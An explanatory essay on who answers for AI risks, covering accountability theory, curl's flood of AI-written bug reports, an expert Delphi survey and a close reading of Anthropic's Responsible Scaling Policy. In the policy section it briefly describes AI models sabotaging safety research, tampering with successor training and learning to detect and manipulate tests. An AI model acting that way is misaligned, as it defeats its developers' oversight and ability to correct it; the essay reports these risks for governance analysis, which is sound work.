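# Which AI safety problems companies answer for, and which fall between them

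## What it means to answer for an AI risk

For some risks from artificial intelligence (AI), it is easy to say who should answer. Suppose a company trains a model that can break into computer networks and keeps it on a badly protected server, and thieves steal it and use it to attack hospitals. The company could have prevented the theft, and the hospitals know whom to question and sue. Now suppose that every AI company's products add a little to the plausible, machine-written falsehoods online, until people stop trusting what they read about medicine or elections. No company produced most of the text, and if any one of them withdrew its product, readers would hardly notice.

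The theft has a risk owner, meaning an actor that can reduce the risk, has a duty to do so, and faces somebody able to enforce that duty. The loss of trust is an unowned risk, because no single actor meets all three conditions. Which responses are worth trying depends on whether the risk has an owner. A regulator can make theft less likely by putting more pressure on one company, but the same pressure does almost nothing for public trust.

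### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

It helps to distinguish between "accountable", "liable" and "responsible", although they are near-synonyms in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the concepts overlap even among specialists.

Under the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, an actor is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to a forum, meaning a body that can judge it and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and what the actor owes the forum. In the theft case, all four have plausible answers. The company owes a court or a regulator an explanation of how the thieves got in, and perhaps money as well. In the case of lost trust, it is unclear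 who is accountable. Forums also differ in power. A journalist can count as a forum under Bovens's definition, and can ask a company difficult questions but cannot fine it.

Liability is a form of accountability in which someone has a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. It does not require blame. Many legal systems apply strict liability to certain kinds of accident, which means the victim receives compensation without having to show that anybody behaved badly. Moral responsibility, by contrast, depends on blame, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg holds that a person is to blame for a harm when she caused it by acting wrongly.

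One actor can bear any of these without the others. Suppose an engineer at the robbed company knew the server was unprotected and kept quiet to meet a deadline. She is morally responsible, though the hospitals will probably sue her employer and the regulator may never learn her name. Under a strict liability rule, the company has to pay whether or not any of its staff made a mistake. Its chief executive, who joined a month after the theft, is neither to blame nor personally liable, but she has to explain the theft to a board that can dismiss her. Whether the company has to pay depends on local law. In 2022, Cooper and colleagues wrote that there were still no clear rules on what technology companies owe when intruders breach their servers.

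### The actors, from chips to states

Several organisations usually handle an AI model before it affects anyone. Chip designers such as Nvidia supply the processors, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out access to them. These suppliers decide who gets computing power in bulk, though they may see little of what a customer does with it. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable general-purpose models. They choose the training data, run the first safety tests, guard the finished model and decide when to release it. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, often on terms the developer sets. They can report what they find but can rarely stop a release.

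A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model in a product or in its own work, such as a bank that answers customers with a chatbot. Users give the system its tasks, and some users intend harm. Regulators enforce rules on everyone named so far and are their most obvious forum. States make the laws that give regulators their powers. They also buy AI, subsidise it and compete with one another over it, so a state can be both judge and participant. No higher authority can reliably compel a state to explain itself.

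One organisation can hold several places in this chain. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and builds them into its own products. More often, the work passes between organisations. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large company that releases a model for general use and a smaller one that adapts it to a narrow task. If the adapted model treats one group of people unfairly, the developer may be at fault for not stating what the model was suitable for, or the deployer for not checking. The unfairness may also have entered with the original data and grown at each later step. An outsider can hardly tell which of these happened. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, which is a fair reply to anyone who uses a long chain as an excuse, but tracing helps only when the harm started at a particular step.

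### Where the idea of an unowned risk comes from

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and called it "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a policy, in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. People commonly respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility. He preferred to ask of each official whether her act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether she acted willingly. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he maintained that the search for responsible individuals is less hopeless than a bare statement of the problem suggests.

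Thompson is probably right about organisations in which somebody did something wrong. When many hands contribute to a harm, several people can each be to blame for a different part of it, as when one firm's careless update meets another firm's careless settings. Asking Thompson's questions will identify them. The questions are much less useful when each contribution is lawful and too small to matter alone. For example, asking which chatbot makers caused the loss of public trust doesn't single any of them out, because each contributed a little.

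Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which she and her co-authors revisited in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. She found many hands at four levels. No one person in a software company makes all the development decisions; separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a program and borrow others from outside; the finished program depends on other programs; and all of it runs on hardware that can also fail. She named three further barriers to accountability. Programmers present bugs as a natural hazard of their trade. People blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Software companies claim full ownership of their products but disclaim liability in the licence terms.

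Machine learning has made some of these excuses more respectable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. When it misses a tumour, they can reply that they always expected some misses. That is true, but it leaves out that people chose the error rate and chose to sell the product. An older case suggests that better forums can achieve some things that looking for culprits cannot. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, applies Nissenbaum's four barriers to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. After the overdoses, the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

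Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to find the person to blame, but there usually is one. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines there may be no such person. He held that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act otherwise. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. A candle's owner is therefore responsible if it burns down the house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. When a machine rewrites its own rules while it runs, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias gives the example of a lift that has taught itself the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to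 his business. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have foreseen what the lift would learn. The responsibility gap consists of cases like this, in which harm occurs and nobody had enough control to take responsibility for it.

The factual premise has held up well. Some abilities of current models surprise even their developers, as the American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin observe in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The conclusion is weaker. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still answer for selling such lifts without a proper warning. That responsibility would rest on a human decision to release a machine whose behaviour the person could not predict. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together. If the two are separated, much of the gap concerns only blame, because a strict liability rule can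 make the manufacturer pay for what it could not foresee.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which an AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, a court has no manufacturer or operator, in any ordinary sense, to summon. Maritime law dealt with a similar problem, absent shipowners, by letting courts seize and sell the ship.

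In all these cases, an official did something wrong or a program or lift failed. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe described risks that can arise without any such fault. Analysts had divided the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system does what nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it for a bad purpose. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) added structure, meaning the situation in which people and organisations make their choices. A new technology can lead sensible people to behave more dangerously by creating a trade-off between private gain and public harm, or by making a contest seem winner-takes-all. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, uses nuclear deterrence as an example in its summary of the article. If AI helped one state find another's hidden missiles, both might become more willing to strike first, even if every system worked as designed and every official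 did their job.

Accident, misuse and structure are ways of looking at a risk more than separate categories. If a company skips a safety test because a rival is about to launch, and then has an accident, the case involves both accident and structure. Still, the structural view explains why an investigation can find no one at fault even when no one has hidden anything.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) contains the closest forerunner of the distinction between owned and unowned risks. It sorts society-wide risks from AI by whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were united, and whether they acted deliberately. Five of its six types presuppose an identifiable creator. The creator's technology may have a bigger effect than expected, have a worse effect than expected, do harm that the creator knows about and tolerates, or be used as a weapon by criminals or by states. The remaining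 type, which is listed first and called diffusion of responsibility, covers harm for which no single institution is primarily responsible. The paper's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

Critch and Russell also tell a story in which the same thing happens slowly. A freely available program predicts whether a person is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, so people with a high predicted risk lose work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use it too, and watch the unemployed most closely. The resulting arrests feed back into the predictions. Each employer has made a small, defensible decision, and the courts struggle to build a case against using public information.

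Critch and Russell sort risks by who caused them, but ownership also depends on whether anyone can hold that actor to account. In another of their stories, a single company, X-corp, runs automated experiments that win it customers by creating problems only its own tools can solve. Employees object, and an outside body audits the company. But the auditors can't understand the opaque system, no law requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and the company carries on. The risk is unowned even though everyone knows whose system it is, so identifying the culprit is a useful first step for a regulator but isn't enough.

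### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" often blurs the distinction. In general use, a systemic risk arises from a whole system of actors or spreads through it, as when one bank's failure drags down the banks that lent to it. Arbel and colleagues use "systemic" in a similarly broad way, for dangers to society at large such as mass unemployment and threats to democracy. The European Union's AI Act uses the term more narrowly. It ties systemic risk to a single model, one of the most capable general-purpose ones, so a named company has to deal with the risk.

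A legislator who asks whether anyone is looking after systemic risk may hear that each frontier developer assesses it and reports the result. Each assessment could be honest and thorough but would cover only that developer's own model. If each trading firm had examined its own algorithm this way before the 2010 flash crash, it might have found nothing wrong, because the crash came from the way the algorithms reacted to one another. Critch and Russell doubt that an individual company could notice such an interaction, and they want one or more institutions to watch for it worldwide. As long as the legislator counts systemic risk as covered, nobody is likely to ask who is watching for these interactions.

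## How to test whether a risk has an owner

In the story of X-corp, everybody knew whose system was doing the damage and nobody could stop it, so a name is not enough. To find out whether a risk has an owner, a regulator can take each actor that might be the owner and ask five questions about it:

1. Can anyone trace the harm to something the actor did or failed to do?
2. Could the actor have reduced the risk at a cost it could bear?
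3. Did it have a duty to do so?
4. Can some body demand an explanation from it and impose a penalty?
5. Can it pay for the harm or repair it?

This list is an original synthesis, and no court or regulator uses it. It combines Thompson's questions about what each official contributed with Bovens's idea of a forum, and adds the question of whether the defendant has money, which any claimant's lawyer would raise. An actor is a risk owner if the answer to all five questions is yes. A regulator can also ask the questions before any harm has happened, by supposing that the harm has occurred.

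### What a "no" means

If nobody can trace the harm to anyone's conduct, there is a gap in causation. Sometimes one actor did cause the harm, but nobody kept the records that would prove it. Logging rules and better investigators can fix that. In other cases, the harm came from many small contributions or from systems that reacted to one another, as in the flash crash of 2010. Better records would then show in more detail what happened, but they wouldn't identify a single actor who caused it.

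If the actor could not have reduced the risk at a bearable cost, the gap is in capacity. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard, in which case the remedy is research. Or the safeguard may exist, but a company that paid for it would lose its customers to rivals that did not. A rule that binds all the companies may make the same cost bearable. A chatbot maker that withdraws its product reduces only its own contribution to a risk, which is easy to confuse with reducing the risk itself.

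A missing duty is a gap in the law that a legislature can close directly. Contracts also create duties, as do a company's published promises, though more weakly.

When no institution can demand an explanation, the law may give none of them the power to question the actor, or a regulator may have that power but employ no one who understands the system. The auditors of X-corp faced both problems.

There is also a gap in capacity when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and the threat of damages beyond its assets does not deter it. Some harms also cannot be repaired, however much a company pays.

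The order of the questions matters because a "no" to an early one can make a later remedy useless. A duty to prevent a harm that nobody knows how to prevent will punish companies without protecting anyone, and a bigger regulator does not help if there is no conduct to investigate. Strict liability is a partial exception, since it compensates victims even when nobody knows how to prevent the harm, and it may lead a company to sell less of a dangerous product.

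### A stolen model

In the opening example, thieves stole a model that could break into computer networks from a company that kept it on a badly protected server. Investigators can probably trace the theft. The server's logs may show how the thieves got in, and the company's files show what protection it had. It is harder to prove that the thieves used the stolen copy to attack a particular hospital, because they might have used another model, such as an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A hospital that cannot prove the link may lose its case even if the company was plainly careless.

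The company could have reduced the risk at a modest cost by taking ordinary precautions, such as restricting staff access and watching for large file transfers. The answer would be less clear if the server had been well protected and the thief had been a foreign intelligence service with years to work on the theft, since no company may be able to afford to keep out such an opponent.

Whether the company had a duty is the least certain of the five answers. A general duty of care, a security statute or the company's own promises might create one, but whether they do varies by country.

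A court can serve as the forum, since it can order the company to hand over its records and pay damages. It can do little about the thieves if the government where they live shelters them, so the company is the better candidate for owner even though the thieves are more to blame.

A large developer could pay several hospitals for lost records and cancelled operations, but it could not recall a file that thieves have copied. If the attacks spread to hundreds of hospitals, the bill might exceed what the company is worth.

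The theft therefore has an owner, though not a firmly established one. A legislator could strengthen the weak answers by writing a security duty into law and requiring developers to keep access logs. Both measures work by changing one company's conduct.

### The flood of bug reports at curl

The second example is real. Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and online services. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws and reported them through HackerOne, a platform that relays such reports. Then AI made it easy to write reports that looked expert. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026), curl received seven submissions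 within sixteen hours in January 2026. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit. On 26 January, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the programme would stop on 31 January.

The junk reports then faded, but the total number of reports grew. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, almost all of them involved AI, and most were now very good. About 15% or 16% identified a confirmed vulnerability, a slightly higher share than before AI. It is unclear how much of this improvement in quality came from ending the payments and how much from better AI tools. By late May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's weekly letter, *Daniel's week* (24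 October 2026), recorded a stretch of about ten a day.

Even a good vulnerability report takes hours to days to assess, although the repair itself is usually quick, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The maintainers are tired, and their other work is delayed. The public is at risk too, because criminals can use the same AI tools to find the same flaws before anyone has fixed them.

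The first step in finding who owns this problem is to try to trace the reports. Each one comes from an account, which doesn't identify the person behind it. According to LWN, a news site on free software, Stenberg asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. People he banned could return the next day under a new name. Reporters also rarely mention which model they used, so a report can almost never be traced to an AI developer. More fundamentally, the harm is the overload, which no single report caused.

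Early on 5 November 2026, curl received an automated email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for security flaws in important free software. The email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg explained in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that curl had asked to join the service and that other people would probably have found and reported the same flaws anyway. If so, the scanner's marginal risk (the risk it added to what would have existed without it) was small, even though 45 reports in one morning are a lot of work.

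Several parties could have reduced the burden. People who send junk reports could first check that the flaw exists, which takes some skill but little money. Model developers have fewer good options. If a model refused to look for flaws, maintainers couldn't use it to find them either, and it can't detect whether a user will check its answer. Developers can make reports easier to handle, as Anthropic did by attaching a way to reproduce each flaw and, in many cases, a suggested repair. The companies that build curl into their products could help most, by paying for more maintainers. Some already buy support contracts, which let Stenberg and a few others work on curl full time, and he wishes more companies would buy them.

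None of these actors has an obvious legal duty to do so. The maintainers have no legal duty to fix flaws either, since a free software project typically gives no guarantees, as Stenberg notes in *ignore the slop* (2026). Their obligation comes from their reputation, their conscience and, if they sell support, their contracts. The flood is therefore wearing out the people who feel most obliged.

The project itself is a weak forum. It can reject a report, ban an account or ridicule the sender in public, and Stenberg found that ridicule worked to some degree. But ridicule is a crude penalty, and one man he mocked told him it had ruined his professional life. A software project has no comparable power over a company whose model wrote the reports.

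The AI companies can pay. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports free software, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, partly to help maintainers cope with automated reports. But the money was a gift that no maintainer could have demanded, and the donors decided the amount. Two months later Stenberg still expected curl to cope alone.

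Junk and accurate reports need different remedies. Sending an unchecked report is bad behaviour, and the gap is mostly in law and enforcement, so a platform that verified identities could close part of it. People who send accurate reports have done nothing wrong, and penalties would discourage them from reporting real flaws. The problem there lies in causation and in the maintainers' capacity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg set out curl's plan to handle reports of low and medium severity in public from 26 October, so that outsiders could help. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

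The flood of reports sent to curl has no owner, because no one can make the AI companies pay for what the senders do. Several actors each have part of what an owner needs. The senders could check their reports, the companies have money, and the maintainers feel a duty.

### Who experts think should act

Many people would say that AI developers ought to do more for the maintainers anyway. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to collect such judgments. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three monthly rounds from September to November 2025.

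The questionnaire covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), and separately scored how vulnerable each was. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median (the middle answer).

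Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Agreement was especially common on risks involving AI system safety or malicious use. "Governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, also scored 4 or 5 on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3 on most, and users scored no higher than moderate. Yet users and the public were rated the most vulnerable, with vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data were among the least vulnerable. Their responsibility is less clear, because Saeri and colleagues describe it as comparatively low in one passage and as moderate to high for many risks in another.

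The experts' written comments show more disagreement than the medians do. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, where it is better to intervene with the platform than with individual users. Another thought governments were even more responsible than private companies, because governments ultimately have to protect the public. A third, writing about discrimination, compared a general-purpose model to a knife. If the law blames the manufacturer for every stabbing, the manufacturer will make blunt knives, so at some point the user has to be responsible.

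The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They made one estimate assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and another assuming that both make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average estimates for the five risks they judged most severe.

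| Risk | If existing practices continue | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

These figures record beliefs, and specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Even so, comparing the columns suggests that joint action can reduce a risk that has no owner. No single company owns the risk from competition, yet the experts thought that practical efforts would cut it by more than half.

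The responsibility scores are harder to use because each one mixes the first three questions of the ownership test. Saeri and colleagues told the experts that responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence, and then asked for one number. Experts might give a developer a 5 because its model causes the harm, and a government the same 5 because protecting people is its job. The scale also didn't measure whether any body can penalise the actor or whether the actor can pay, so the scores show who experts think should act rather than who can be made to.

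Where the experts worked also matters. Among those who gave an employer, about 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. People outside government and frontier AI companies were therefore mostly assigning work to people inside them. Their judgments may still be right, but a developer might be able to say more about which safeguards it can afford. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a dispute about values, which more data would not settle.

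Developers and governments can both score high for the same risk because they have different jobs. Drivers are responsible for driving safely and the police for enforcing the speed limit, and each job is easier if someone does the other. In the stolen model example, the developer would secure the server, and the government would write the security rule and inspect. If one failed, the other might still prevent the theft.

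The arrangement breaks down when the developer and the government each wait for the other to act. A developer can say that it will follow rules once they exist, while a legislature waits for the industry to agree on good practice. Saeri and colleagues call this an accountability sink, in which many parties share a responsibility and none of them ends up holding it. They also give a reason to expect both to weaken together. A developer that spends money protecting its model bears the cost alone, while everyone benefits. The same competitive pressure tempts it to lobby for weaker rules. A high score for both is therefore reassuring only if the government is willing to act against the developer.

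One developer acting alone could not prevent some risks, however willing it was. The list of 24 includes unemployment, competition and failures that arise when many AI systems interact. Developers scored highly on nearly every risk, so they must have scored highly on several that none of them could prevent alone. Saeri and colleagues trace the persistence of inequality and concentrated power to the structure of markets, which a company's safety team cannot change. A score of 5 on such a risk is best read as a demand that developers contribute to a solution. It gives a court no reason to hold any one of them liable for all of the harm.

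### Whether responsibility gaps exist

Some philosophers, such as Daniel Tigard, would object to this search for missing owners because they hold that existing practices can always assign responsibility. They reject Matthias's claim that learning machines could leave nobody responsible for a harm. People have long dealt with harms that nobody intended or foresaw by demanding explanations, withdrawing trust and making somebody pay. The owner of Matthias's lift, for example, could demand an explanation from the manufacturer and refuse to buy another. On this view, talk of a responsibility gap is also dangerous because it gives companies an excuse.

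The law gives this position some support. A bank that lets an AI system approve payments remains answerable to its regulator, much as it would if an employee had approved them. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why this may become harder to justify for AI agents, which choose their own means of reaching a goal set by a user. Regulation normally assumes that the responsible firm knows the risks of its activity and can control them. The developer of an AI agent knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the bank using it may not know those weaknesses. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. A risk may also come from the way their products interact, and appear only once the bank starts using the system.

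Reed and colleagues point out that the law does not usually make people answer for everything their tools do, so the bank may not be responsible for the agent's action just because it chose to use the agent. Responsibility usually depends on what people could have foreseen and what precautions they took. If nobody could have foreseen the agent's action, that approach may let everyone off. Reed and colleagues propose regulation that would keep the bank primarily responsible and extend some duties to the companies that supplied and adapted the model. Microsoft helped to fund the work, although a proposal to regulate suppliers hardly favours a company that is one.

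Much of this dispute disappears once we separate assigning responsibility for a harm from owning a risk. Tigard's side is probably right that a determined court or legislature can nearly always find somebody to answer for a harm. It could even fine every chatbot maker for the loss of public trust, but if none of them can restore that trust, the risk will stay much the same. A regulator needs someone who can reduce the risk and can be made to do so, and sometimes no such party exists, even if there is always someone to blame.

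Some critics of current AI rules argue that companies should have to assess particular uses of AI, but not systemic risks. They say harm depends as much on the people and organisations around a model as on the model itself. With help from patients and outside specialists, a hospital can study what happens when its nurses rely on a chatbot during a night shift, but it can't study the chatbot's effect on democracy. A company that claims to have done so may produce little more than paperwork. The argument fits the ownership test well, because each organisation would be responsible for the risks it can trace and reduce.

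One good reply is that some dangers arise before any deployer is involved. Thieves who steal a model will not assess the risks of using it, so only the developer can act in time. Saeri and colleagues similarly think that action by deployers or users against the most severe harms would come too late or be too small. Another good reply is that somebody still has to assess the combined effects of many uses. Companies may be the wrong choice because they have an interest in the result, but if they are excused, a legislature would have to give the task to a public body with access to their data.

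## What developers promise, and what they promise only if others do

A developer can take on a duty before the law requires it by making a promise in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. An auditor checking whether the company is responsible for a risk has to work out which of its statements bind it, and whether they still bind it when a rival behaves badly.

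Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer ought to do. Version 3.0 introduced this separation on 24 February 2026. Several revisions followed, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

### Four kinds of clause

The clauses in a safety framework differ in how much an outsider can demand on the strength of them.

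| Kind of clause | Example from Anthropic's July text | What an outsider can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional promise | Publish a report on the company's risks every three to six months | The report, whatever rivals do |
| Non-binding goal | Complete ambitious security research projects | An honest account of whether the company met the goal |
| Competitor-contingent commitment | Delay a very capable model while no rival is close | A delay, if the company agrees that no rival is close |
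| Recommendation to others | Every developer should show that even its own staff could not use its models to cause a catastrophe | Nothing from any particular company |

The wording of a promise doesn't reliably show how firm it is. In its table of planned safeguards, Anthropic writes that it "will" complete the security research, which sounds unconditional. But according to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments from elsewhere, and the research projects come from the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, and says they are not hard commitments. An auditor therefore has to trace each "will" to its source document.

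Even an unconditional promise lasts only as long as the policy does. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can appoint some of its directors. The company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

Most of the unconditional promises are about procedure. Anthropic promises to publish reports, to let staff report breaches anonymously, and to pay for a roughly annual outside review. The review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the results were safe. An auditor can easily check whether a report came out on time, but a promise to publish on time does not oblige the company to keep risk below any particular level.

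### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards. The promise held whatever other developers did, so a regulator could have applied it by looking at Anthropic alone. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contains the promise.

Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which each actor does better by not restraining itself, though all would do better if everyone showed restraint. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

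Anthropic's argument against pausing alone combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a lone pause would hurt the business of the company that pauses. This is easy to believe, and the natural remedy is a rule that binds every company. The second is that a lone pause could leave the public less safe. That holds only if the company that pauses is safer than the rival that takes its place, which every developer is inclined to believe about itself.

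In April, after readers had found the wording unclear, Anthropic clarified in its log of changes that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought a pause appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). In the July text, the company goes a little further and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. Neither statement gives an outsider anything to enforce, since any company is free to stop work on its own product.

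### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

The policy's central table has four rows, one for each level of capability that Anthropic thinks calls for stronger safeguards. Each row lists the company's own plan beside its recommendation for the whole industry.

The first row covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), rewards for people who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the model. The industry-wide recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously, though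 it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

Of the risks in the table, this one comes closest to being fully owned, and it has already been tested. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that the classifiers had not run on some traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the disclosure, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000 and explains that their conversations were labelled for internal use. Anthropic's main worry was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere. On a plain reading, the company fell short of an unconditional promise for at least the last weeks of that period. The public learned of this because Anthropic chose to publish it, and the policy gives outsiders no way to impose a penalty.

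The second row covers models that could help a well-funded team to develop a new weapon, potentially with consequences as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that developers withstand even well-resourced attackers, but doesn't say that it expects to meet this standard itself. Doing so would probably require "SL4", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to stop most operations by capable state hackers. Mowshowitz notes that in August the company's security was still at ASL-3 and that attacks by nation states were out of scope.

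Anthropic has also changed the definition that triggers the duty in this row. In February the definition covered models that could "significantly help" such a team. Since May it has covered models that can stand in for the scarce experts the team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other ways a model might help. Because Anthropic defines the trigger itself, it also influences when its duty begins.

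The third row concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions. A model with wide access inside an AI company could sabotage safety research or tamper with the training of its successors. Anthropic plans to describe its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its regular reports. The recommended standard is a strong argument that a company's systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but can't guarantee it if models learn to detect and manipulate tests.

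The last row applies when AI can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or when automated research doubles the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. The plan is long and includes the security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and at least one outside review. The recommendation is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue that no state-backed user, insider (including the chief executive) or AI acting by itself is likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of its own prospects only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, which it could do even if every company, itself included, were unsafe.

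Anthropic's promises therefore become weaker, relative to its own standard, as the models become more powerful. It expects to meet the standard for help with known weapons, but for automated research it expects only to do better than its rivals. A legislator looking for risks that no company answers for could start with the differences between the policy's two columns, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing both.

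### When Anthropic would still wait

Some of what the old pledge covered survives in an appendix on competitors, which sets out three scenarios.

If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment to get that argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

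Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, and it promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection. In the remaining scenario, a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

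The promises to delay are narrower than they may appear, because "highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research. The ability to help terrorists build a new pathogen would not by itself make a model trigger those promises. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic judged in August that its models could not yet replace its research staff. Its strongest internal model diagnosed 62.8% of a set of difficult past research problems, while Anthropic would expect a full substitute to diagnose about 85%.

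No scenario covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and it is probably the one in which the public would most want somebody to wait.

The conditions are also hard to verify. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. A company that would rather continue development can honestly conclude that the evidence about its rivals is unclear. If two developers made matching promises and each waited for strong evidence about the other, both could keep their promises without slowing down. Such promises would be far more useful if a third party inspected both developers and told each what it found.

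Anthropic has added one internal check. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the company's risk assessment and plans. If the argument for continuing depends heavily on the company's marginal risk being small, the board and the trust must also approve the assessment. If the company thinks industry-wide risk is high and uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe how it compares with competitors, how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to press for regulation. Directors and trustees can refuse, so they are a real forum, but they are part of the organisation whose conduct they judge.

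### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat their rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, committed the company to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability in certain areas. For "Critical" capability, it also required safeguards during development. OpenAI reserved the right to lower these requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

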